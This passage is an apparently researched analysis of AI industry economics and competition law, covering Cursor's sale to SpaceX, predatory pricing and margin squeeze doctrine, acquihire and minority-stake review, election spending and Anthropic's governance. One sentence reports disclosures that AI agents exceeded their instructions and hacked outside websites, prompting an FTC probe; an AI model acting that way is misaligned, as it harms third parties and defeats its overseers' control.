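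SpaceX now has reasons both to favor Grok and to keep offering other companies' models in Cursor. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a merger of a model developer and an application company improves the application by removing the fee paid for the model, but it also ties the application to that model. The merger benefits customers if experience with the model is valuable enough, and can hurt them if a rival's model would have been easier to adapt. SpaceX has partly avoided this drawback by continuing to offer other companies' models. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, points out that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models, a reputation that the Grok name puts at risk.

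SpaceX's revenue gives it another reason to stay on good terms with the others. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX's AI division, which leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, of which Cursor brought in $608 million, or about 8%. Anthropic therefore rents chips from SpaceX, while SpaceX's coding tool, Cursor, buys Anthropic's models and competes with Claude Code. SpaceX and Anthropic could each hurt the other, which may be why neither has cut the other off.

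### Law, customer service and office work

Coding is an unusually hard market for application companies because programmers use so many tokens. In other fields, the model can account for a small part of the price. If a customer service company charges $1 for each problem its software solves and spends 10 cents of that on a model, a supplier with the same 70% margin could run the model for its own tool at a cost of 3 cents. That 7-cent advantage on a $1 sale is not much of a threat, compared with $21 on a $20 subscription in the coding example.

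One of the podcast's hosts also argued that companies selling finished work should see their margins widen, because the tokens they buy from model companies keep getting cheaper while they can charge by comparison with a person's wages, which do not fall. Casado agreed, unless the model companies enter the market and subsidize their own product.

Anthropic has entered the market for office work with Claude Cowork, its tool for non-programmers. Wang described giving it a raw file of customer data and getting back an analysis of how many customers a company keeps over time. Her team used to do this analysis by hand, and they checked the numbers and found them right. She used Anthropic's product directly, without going through an application company.

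Shares in software companies fell in early 2026, after Anthropic added tools for law and other office work. The fall is evidence that investors were worried, but share prices can drop a long way before any customer leaves. For example, investors who want a 10% return and expect a company's profits to grow 6% a year forever will pay 25 times next year's profit. If they lower the expected growth to 4%, they will pay about 17 times, a third less, even though the company's sales have not changed.

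Menlo Ventures estimated that AI startups received 63% of what businesses spent on AI applications in 2025, up from 36% in 2024, and that established software companies received the rest. This suggests that the established companies were losing ground to new application companies before Anthropic's office tools appeared. However, Menlo invests in such startups, and its split between startups and established companies doesn't show how much went to applications sold by the model companies themselves.

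Casado was more hopeful about some older kinds of software, namely databases and the tools that monitor and log computer systems. He called these the most underinvested part of the market. Customers do not buy them for the text a model writes, so a better model does not replace them. Agents that write more software might even need more databases.

### Which defenses have held?

Offering several suppliers' models has protected only the larger application companies. Cursor could go on selling Anthropic's and Google's models while OpenAI was threatening to leave, and OpenAI stood to lose more than $1 billion a year if it left. Windsurf was too small for its business to matter much to Anthropic. Easy switching can also help a company gain users and make them easier to lose. Grok Build's terminal tool can import a user's Claude Code settings and pick up unfinished work from Claude Code or Codex,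 and a competitor could make leaving Grok Build just as easy.

Open-weight models did more to lower Cursor's costs. A supplier cannot withdraw a model that its customer already has, or raise its price. But most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which has become a political risk. In November 2026, The Record reported, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Cursor's maker among the American companies using them. The chairs called the trend a security risk and recommended barring such models from federal contract work.

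Cursor's data turned out to be valuable, but it did not keep the company independent. Musk said that recent versions of Grok improved greatly after training on a large amount of it. An application company with good records of how people work is worth buying because a model company cannot easily get such data by spending more on chips. Once the company is bought, its data strengthens the model company. This differs from Casado's February account, in which the supplier learns from its customers for free, because here a model company had to pay for the whole business.

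Regulated trades can give companies built on models some protection by slowing model companies' entry. A lawyer remains responsible for a document that a model drafted, so a law firm also pays for secure handling of clients' files, reliable sources and a record of who checked what. A model company can add these features or buy a company that has them. Wang first suggested that models might already be good enough at law for value to move elsewhere, but withdrew the example because models were still improving at legal work.

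Wang expected value to shift to services and implementation once models were good enough, and programming has moved partly in that direction. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes checking code as the biggest bottleneck now that agents write so much of it. Cursor bought Graphite, which makes code review tools, before selling itself to SpaceX. But better models can also check code, so a company that depends on code review has to stay ahead of the companies that supply its models.

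## What can competition law do about it?

Most steps in a capital flywheel are legal. A company may raise as much as investors will give it, spend the money on a better model, and take customers from rivals who cannot keep up. Buyers usually gain from this. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolizing a market in the United States, but the Supreme Court held in Grinnell (1966) that the ban does not cover a monopoly that grew from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". EU law also lets a company become dominant and forbids only the abuse of that position.

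A regulator therefore has to find conduct that harms competition other than by winning customers with a better product. For most kinds of conduct, it must also prove market power. US courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of its market, and usually expect about two thirds. EU courts presume dominance at 50%. Menlo Ventures estimates that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models but 54% of the spending on coding, so a case could depend on whether coding models are a separate market. That would be hard to argue if Casado is right that buyers prefer one general model for everything.

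### Selling below cost

In Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson (1993), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff claiming predatory pricing must show that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs and that the seller was likely to earn back its losses later. Most courts measure costs by average variable cost, which includes the cost of serving customers but not research or other fixed costs. Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker with about 12% of the market, had sold below cost for 18 months to hurt a smaller rival. It still won because it could have recovered its losses only if the other large cigarette makers had raised their prices too, which the Court thought unlikely.

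Suppose a model company sells a coding tool for $20 a month. Nine in ten subscribers use $10 worth of requests a month at API prices, and the tenth uses $200 worth. If running the model costs the company 30% of the API price, it spends $3 on each light user and $60 on the heavy one, or $8.70 on average. It loses $40 a month on the heavy user, but its price is more than twice its average variable cost, so the claim fails on the first condition. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its margins are also wide, since compute for serving customers took about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Model companies lose money mainly on research, which average variable cost excludes.

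A company's overall margin can hide a product that sells below cost, and outsiders seldom know the margin on a single product. A regulator can demand the records, but a rival suing in the United States must present a plausible claim before it can force the company to hand them over.

Falling costs also make it harder to judge whether a price is below cost. The price of a given level of capability has been dropping about 13-fold a year, and the cost of providing it has probably dropped at a similar rate. Suppose a company sells a one-year subscription for $20 a month when serving the customer costs $40 a month. If that cost falls 13-fold over the year, it drops below $20 after a little more than three months and averages $14.40 a month. A court would find the price below cost if it looked only at the first quarter, but not if it looked at the whole year. The cost might not fall at all if customers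 move to newer models that need more compute.

The second condition is harder still to meet. If a company lost $2 billion on subsidies and then charged ten million subscribers $5 a month more, it would need over three years to get the money back. Rivals have recently matched leading models within months, and some give their models away. Courts also look for recovery through higher prices later, so they could miss the kind of scheme Wansley and Weinstein describe, in which investors get their money back by selling shares.

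The EU test is easier to meet once a company is dominant. Under the AKZO judgment of 1991, courts presume that a price below average variable cost is abusive. A price above that but below average total cost, which includes fixed costs, is abusive if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. If training adds $14 a month per subscriber in the example, total cost is $22.70 and the $20 price falls into the second range. Internal messages about crushing a rival would then be important evidence of such a plan. The European Commission does not have to prove that the company could recover its losses.

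But EU cases are slow. Between 2009 and 2011 the chip designer Qualcomm sold some mobile-data chips below cost to hold back Icera, a small British rival. The Commission fined Qualcomm €242 million in 2019, and an EU court upheld almost all of the fine in 2024. By then Nvidia had long since bought Icera and closed the modem business.

### When a supplier competes with its customers

In the same example, an application company with the same mix of users would pay its supplier an average of $29 a month per user. If it also charges $20, it loses $9 a month on each. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. In the EU, a dominant supplier commits an abuse if a rival as efficient as the supplier's own retail business could not make a profit while paying its wholesale price and matching its retail price. Here, that rival would lose money. The US Supreme Court rejected such claims in Pacific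 Bell v. linkLine (2009), holding that a supplier with no duty to sell to a rival may set both prices as it likes, as long as its retail price is not predatory.

A US supplier usually has no duty to sell to a rival. The main exception comes from the 1985 Aspen Skiing case. The owner of three ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth and refused to sell that rival lift tickets, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court saw no reason for giving up those sales except to hurt the smaller company. In 2004 it described the ruling as close to the limit of what antitrust law covers.

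Anthropic's decision to cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude looks a little like Aspen Skiing, since Anthropic ended a profitable relationship with a customer that was about to join a competitor. But Windsurf could buy models elsewhere, and Anthropic did not have a monopoly. A supplier short of chips may also lose nothing by refusing a customer, because it can sell the same capacity to someone else. OpenAI wanted to stop supplying Cursor because it didn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, which is the kind of business justification courts tend to accept.

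EU law used to be almost as permissive. Under the Bronner judgment of 1998, a dominant company had to share what it had built only if a rival could not do business without it. In February 2025 the EU's highest court relaxed this rule in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for using phone apps in cars. Google had kept out an app for finding charging stations. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for outsiders to use, refusing access can be abusive even if the outsider could do business without it. A model sold through an API seems to be such a platform, though no court has yet decided the question.

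Regulators have begun to apply these rules to chatbots. In late 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to bar general-purpose chatbots other than its own. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change that December, and the European Commission opened an investigation. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to order the company to let rivals back in while the case continued.

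#### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that connect businesses with consumers, so regulators don't have to prove an abuse in each case. The Commission normally designates a company as a gatekeeper if it is worth at least €75 billion or has €7.5 billion in yearly EU sales, and its service has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of others or use its business customers' private data to compete with them. The data rule would directly address Casado's point that a model company can learn from its API customers which markets to enter.

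But the DMA applies only to listed types of service, and AI models are not on the list. ChatGPT might qualify as a search engine or a virtual assistant. Its search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, by OpenAI's count. Even if ChatGPT did qualify, the duties would not necessarily cover the API. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so it might never reach 45 million consumers. In June 2024, France's competition authority proposed that the Commission consider designating the cloud services through which companies rent models. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their cloud services, and it aims to finish in about a year.

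### Purchases and stakes that merger rules miss

US law forbids a purchase of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition. Under their guidelines, federal agencies presume harm if a merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points and gives the merged company over 30% of the market. This rule can limit a leader's acquisitions, as the market for AI coding tools shows. In February 2026, Claude Code had 45% of the combined revenue of the three main products and Cursor had 36%. If Anthropic had bought Cursor, the index would have risen by 2 × 45 × 36 = 3,240 points. Even if the three products made up only half of the market, the index would have risen by 810 points and the combined share would have been about 40%.

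A buyer with 1% of the three-product market would have added only 72 points. Merger law therefore lets a squeezed application company sell itself to a model company that is behind, as Cursor did. Such sales may be good for competition among model companies, but they don't keep application companies independent.

Agencies usually learn of a deal because the parties have to report it before completing it, and each country has its own rules about which deals must be reported.

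| Jurisdiction | Main conditions for review |
|---|---|
| United States | Purchase of voting shares or assets worth more than $133.9 million (2026) |
| European Union | At least two of the companies have EU sales above €250 million, or €100 million under a second test |
| United Kingdom | Target's UK sales above £100 million, or large shares of supply |
| Germany | Sales thresholds, or a price above €400 million for a company with substantial German operations |
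| India | Sales and asset thresholds, or a price above 20 billion rupees (over $200 million) for a company with substantial Indian operations |

These descriptions of the merger tests are simplified. A startup can be worth billions before it has much revenue, so tests based on sales miss it. The US test is based on price, but a buyer can keep the price below the threshold. Small purchases often fall below it, according to *Can Your Deal Withstand Heightened FTC and DOJ "Killer Acquisition" Scrutiny?* (Hoppe, 2026). Hoppe, a lawyer who advises technology companies, wrote in December that US agencies increasingly suspect such deals of being "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a startup to stop it from becoming a competitor.

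#### License-and-hire deals

A buyer can also avoid the US rule, whatever the deal's price, if it buys neither voting shares nor assets. An exclusive license counts as an asset under the filing rules, but a non-exclusive one does not, and employees are free to change jobs. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, describes how large technology companies combine non-exclusive licenses with hiring to get a startup's technology and best staff without triggering formal review.

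The leading test of this practice is Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models and is unrelated to xAI's Grok. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy a non-exclusive license to Groq's chip technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. Groq remained a separate company, and nobody filed the deal for competition review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price at $17 billion. In a letter to Nvidia, Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put it at $20 billion and wrote that the deal seemed designed to evade regulators.

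The Justice Department began investigating soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid review. US filing rules let the agencies disregard steps taken for that purpose. An Nvidia spokesperson said the deal showed the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers.

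Investigators could seek fines if they find wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. A fine for failing to file would be a weak deterrent. At the 2025 rate of $53,088 a day, Nvidia would owe about $18 million by early December 2026, roughly a thousandth of the deal's price. The department can also challenge the deal itself, because the ban on anticompetitive purchases applies whether or not a filing is due. To win, the department would have to prove that Nvidia acquired assets and that competition suffered.

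The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares this work with the Justice Department. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that it was also beginning to check whether companies were using such hiring deals to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Soon afterwards, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged both agencies to examine Google's deal with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq as they would ordinary mergers.

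European authorities faced this question earlier, when Microsoft paid about $650 million in March 2024 for a license from the chatbot maker Inflection and hired most of its staff. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that a team and its know-how can amount to a business, so the deal was a merger. The European Commission also considered it a merger, but the deal was below the EU sales thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review it anyway, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in a September 2024 case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina that countries cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves. Germany's competition authority also called the deal a merger, but found Inflection had too little business in Germany for a review.

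Some countries have used powers to call in smaller deals for review. Italy did so with Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai and passed the case to the European Commission, which approved the purchase in December 2024.

#### Minority stakes

The CMA can review a stake that gives the investor "material influence" over a company's policy, a lower standard than control. It examined five deals between large technology companies and AI developers.

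| Deal | Date of decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No power to review, because Microsoft's stake gave it too little influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, approved because Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No power to review, because Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No power to review, because Google lacked material influence |
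| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No power to review, because Microsoft's influence, which dated from 2019, had not become control |

In four of the five cases, the CMA therefore never assessed the effect on competition. The Amazon decision shows that a size test can miss a deal made before the company grows. If 5% of Anthropic's sales were in the UK, it would have passed the present £100 million threshold once its yearly revenue reached about $2.7 billion, which happened in 2025. Amazon's deal came before then, and the CMA cannot review it again unless Amazon's influence grows. Germany's competition authority had the same problem with Microsoft's first investments in OpenAI. It decided in November 2023 that it could not review them because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany at the time, but warned that a further increase in Microsoft's influence might need review.

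In the United States, companies have to report purchases of voting shares. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), so they could invest billions without a filing.

### Exclusive compute and shared directors

The FTC's staff spent a year studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything, so the staff could read internal documents that the public had not seen. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion, and the developers had promised to spend much of that money on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic had then committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. In its draft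 prospectus of September 2026, each commitment was about $110 billion.

One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it would at least recover the cost of data centers built for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself. Another could see its partner's customer count and weekly revenue. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and one called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Casado worried about model companies learning from their customers, but here the cloud companies were learning from the model companies they supplied. FTC staff were concerned that such information would help the cloud companies compete with their partners.

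The staff identified two ways exclusive terms might harm competition. A cloud company might withhold scarce chips from developers other than its partner, and a developer tied to one cloud company could not help another grow. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. Technical barriers also make it hard to switch cloud companies. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and was still moving them 17 months later.

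US courts judge an exclusive contract by how much of the market it closes to rivals. In the main precedent, Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal (1961), a power company had agreed to buy all the coal for a new plant from one supplier for 20 years. The Supreme Court upheld the contract because it covered less than 1% of the coal in the relevant region. Courts now tend to worry when exclusive contracts cover about 30% to 40% of a market.

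Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 28% of the compute of the five largest developers at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of the world's compute, so its contracts would probably have been lawful even if all of them had been exclusive. Compute contracts have also become less exclusive. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's only cloud provider in return for the first chance to supply new capacity, and in October it gave up that right too. Anthropic buys compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. However, a court could consider several companies' contracts together, so it might reach a different conclusion in a shortage where a few developers had reserved most new chips.

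The law on shared directors is simpler because it doesn't require proof of harm. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids one person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations. Reid Hoffman, the co-author of *Blitzscaling*, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for over three years. The companies hardly competed for most of that time, and he left OpenAI's board in March 2023, soon after Microsoft launched its own chatbot. Microsoft later took a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board and gave it up in July 2024 as regulators paid more attention.

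Venture firms may be more exposed. If one partner of a firm sits on the board of a coding company and another on the board of a model company that sells a coding agent, the agencies can argue that the firm itself holds both seats. Such overlaps are exempt when the competing sales are under 2% of either company's total. A model company with $10 billion in sales, $150 million of it from coding tools, would qualify, but Anthropic would not, because it has billions in sales from Claude Code. The usual remedy is for one of the partners to resign from the board.

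#### What followed the FTC study

The FTC's staff did not find that anyone had broken the law, and the commissioners disagreed about the staff's conclusions. Ferguson, who became chair three days later, voted to publish the findings, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he advised readers to skip the part on possible harms because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers that might challenge them, without stifling a new technology or driving it abroad. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objections and suggested a different subject for future study, whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech.

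The law firm Squire Patton Boggs found that the staff's concerns were largely the same as those of the European Commission and the CMA. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025) described the practical weight of the staff's concerns under the new administration as uncertain.

In 2026 the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, after disclosures that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation is not an antitrust case, but it could lead to rules or penalties that change competition.

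Asian authorities have mostly produced studies. Japan's Fair Trade Commission published a discussion paper on generative AI in October 2024 and a fuller report in June 2025, covering access to chips and data, companies that favor their own products, and partnerships. South Korea's authority published a report in December 2024 that raised similar concerns about exclusive deals and tying, which means making customers take one product to get another. The Competition Commission of India published a market study in October 2025 that suggested companies audit their own AI systems for competition problems. Germany can go further without a new law, because since 2021 its authority has been able to name companies of "paramount significance" across markets and forbid them to favor their own products. It has named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is AI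 models.

### Proposals for new rules

Existing law deals with particular acts, and many people who worry about concentration want rules that apply before anyone has done harm.

The most drastic option is separation, which would bar a company that sells access to its models from selling applications that compete with its customers. Congress did something similar in 1906, when it stopped railroads from carrying most goods that they had produced themselves. But a model is harder to separate from an application than coal is from a railroad. Claude Code and ChatGPT are fairly thin layers of software around models that their makers train partly for those uses, so a ban might mean worse products. It would also leave foreign companies such as Alibaba free to keep combining models, cloud services and applications.

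A milder rule, equal access, would require a model company to offer customers the same models its own application uses, at the same time and on the same terms. Equal timing would have protected Cursor from losing access to OpenAI's next model. Equal prices would help application companies less, because the model company's application division could pay the API division $29 for each subscriber and lose $9 while the company as a whole still made $11.30. To help application companies compete on price, the rule would also have to forbid a retail price below the API bill. The model company could comply by cutting its API price or by raising its subscription from $20 to $29. If it raised the subscription, consumers would pay more to protect application companies.

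Portability rules would let customers take their data, settings and usage records to another supplier. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to make switching easier, and forbids them to charge for it from January 2027. But a supplier that expects to lose its customers has less reason to win them with low prices. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* covers a related case, in which the government requires a developer to share everything that would help customers adapt its model. The rule makes a rival's model so easy to adopt that the customer will leave anyway, so the developer charges a high early fee instead of the low one it would otherwise use to keep the customer. The customer may then invest less in adapting the model, even though adapting it has become easier.

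This "openness trap" can disappear if customers can take their experience with them, because a low fee would then do little to keep them with the developer. Portability therefore makes an openness rule safer, though it may also make low introductory prices rarer. This result comes from a theoretical model with one established developer, one newcomer and one customer, and the openness rule helps under other conditions.

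Governments could support open-weight models, for example by paying for their development, without forcing any company to publish its own. Such models would make application companies less dependent on their suppliers. But once a model is public, nobody can withdraw it from criminals or hostile governments, and every foreign rival gets it for free.

Public compute would give researchers and small developers cheap access to chips. In February 2025 the European Union announced €20 billion in total for a few very large AI data centers, spread over several years. Anthropic alone has to pay about $71 billion for compute and leases in the year to September 2027, so public compute on this scale is more likely to help specialists and researchers than to create another leading model company.

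Subsidizing customers could help the leading developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* finds that when a developer would otherwise keep its fee low to retain a customer, a government subsidy for that customer's bill can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy. If the fee were $10 and the government paid $2, the developer might charge $13, and the customer would pay $11. Giving compute to new developers avoids this problem because it adds competitors instead of demand.

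The last proposal would require companies to disclose circular financing by their suppliers. France's authority asked in 2024 for more transparency about large technology companies' investments. Anthropic had to publish its commitments to suppliers when it listed its shares, but OpenAI, which depends more on investors, is still private. A rule that covered large private companies would help lenders and regulators judge how much demand is real. But it might also help a handful of cloud companies learn what the others charge, which would make it easier for them to keep prices high without agreeing to.

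### Rules that protect the leaders

Any of these rules could strengthen the companies it targets. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's late-2026 revenue but 10% of the revenue of a startup with $500 million in sales. A rule can avoid this by applying only above a certain size, as the DMA does, but this gives companies just below the threshold a reason to stay there.

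Stricter merger control may also make it harder for startups to raise money. Many investors expect to get their money back when a larger company buys the startup, so they may invest less if regulators are likely to stop the sale. *Antitrust Enforcement Over-deters Acquisitions, Squeezing Smaller Startups and Venture Capital Investors* (CCIA, 2025) makes this argument. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, represents large technology companies that often buy startups, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Investors can sometimes be paid without an acquisition, as Windsurf's were through a license-and-hire deal after a purchase by OpenAI fell through. The effect of a sale on competition depends on the buyer, since a sale to the market leader removes a challenger, while a sale to a trailing company can strengthen one.

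Ferguson's fear that regulation could push AI development abroad is harder to assess. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders on much smaller budgets, so American companies might lose their lead if a rule slowed them. Yet a country with several strong model companies is less exposed if one of them fails, and American capability has grown fastest while American companies have competed fiercely. The objection is strongest against rules that restrict what a company can build, such as separation, and weakest against merger review, which does not.

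In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Competitors that agree to limit development risk breaking the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. That fall, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson had already questioned their sincerity in asking for more safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

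A joint slowdown would be worth a great deal to the leading companies, whatever their motives. Each has to pay for expensive new models because the others do, and an agreement to slow down would let them all earn more from the models they already have. The agreement would work only if other developers, including Chinese and open-weight ones, slowed down too, so the companies would probably need the government to restrain them. An exemption from competition law that covered only sharing safety research, or pauses ordered and supervised by a public authority, would carry less anticompetitive risk than one that let competitors decide among themselves how fast to develop.

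## What would concentration of this kind mean for political power?

A company that has much of the AI industry's money or customers could gain political power in three ways. It could pay for election campaigns and lobbying, become a supplier that governments cannot replace, or control AI that does work rulers have always needed other people to do. The 2026 elections and a dispute with the US military provide evidence on the first two. The case for the third is still mostly theoretical.

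### Election spending

Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC network, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the firm where Casado is a partner, gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its biggest donors. NOTUS (2026) reported that the network and its affiliated nonprofits raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

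Anthropic has backed a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the larger sum spent for him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios warned in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) against treating the result as a simple success for super PAC money.

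AI groups then mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was in South Carolina, where its affiliates spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, put the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centers with helping the Democrats.

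White counted crypto and AI spending together. Those industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Senate race in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence about AI companies.

Counting victories is just as misleading. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026). White argues that such groups give modest sums to near-certain winners to gain the candidates' goodwill and raise their own win rates.

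AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle. Anthropic alone takes in that much in about ten hours at its third-quarter rate, so the industry could have spent far more. It held back because its money had become a liability for the candidates who received it. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

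Campaign spending can influence politicians it never targets. In 2024 the crypto industry spent heavily to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and Congress passed a major crypto law the next year. The threat of similar spending worked on other lawmakers the way a price war in one market scares off competitors in others. Brown won a Senate seat in 2026 despite the $64 million, and White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear such spending.

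Lobbying is harder to measure because so much of it is private. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews the most advanced models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The groups objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to new models. A few companies can negotiate privately with the government far more easily than hundreds can.

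### Governments and their suppliers

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, bought Claude from Anthropic under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could also have driven away customers among military contractors, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models.

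Anthropic sued, and a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But two months later, Nolan still described the legal fight as ongoing.

Both sides could withstand the dispute because the market had several suppliers and many customers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day of the break, and Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses. If only one company had made a model good enough for military use, the government would have had to accept that company's limits or take control of it. An elected government should not have to let a supplier decide military policy, but a supplier's refusal can also protect citizens from their government. Having several suppliers weakens both a supplier's influence over policy and the protection its refusal can give, since a government that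 dislikes one company's limits can go to another.

SpaceX is harder to replace. It launches satellites and astronauts for the government, runs the Starlink satellite network, and now owns xAI's models. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Trump, Elon Musk said SpaceX would begin decommissioning the spacecraft that NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the space station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

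### Who controls the money

Companies that raise money usually give up some control, because new shareholders get votes. The largest AI companies have mostly avoided this. The table shows Anthropic's share classes, based on its prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Held by | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
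| A | Public investors, founders and others | Together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

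The co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, but their control doesn't depend on how many shares they keep. The Class F share expires only after the company that holds it has had fewer than three co-founders in it for 90 days.

The Trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in Anthropic, and one was empty in October. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organization, and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in June. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, and that the Trust's governing agreement is not public. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will really run Anthropic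 only once enough founders have left.

Public shareholders elect none of the directors unless the founders are deadlocked, in which case the Class F votes follow the public vote. They can sell their shares, or sue if they think the board has ignored the public benefit that Anthropic's charter requires it to weigh against profit. To sue under Delaware law, they must hold at least $2 million of a listed company's stock, about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. Directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest will usually win.

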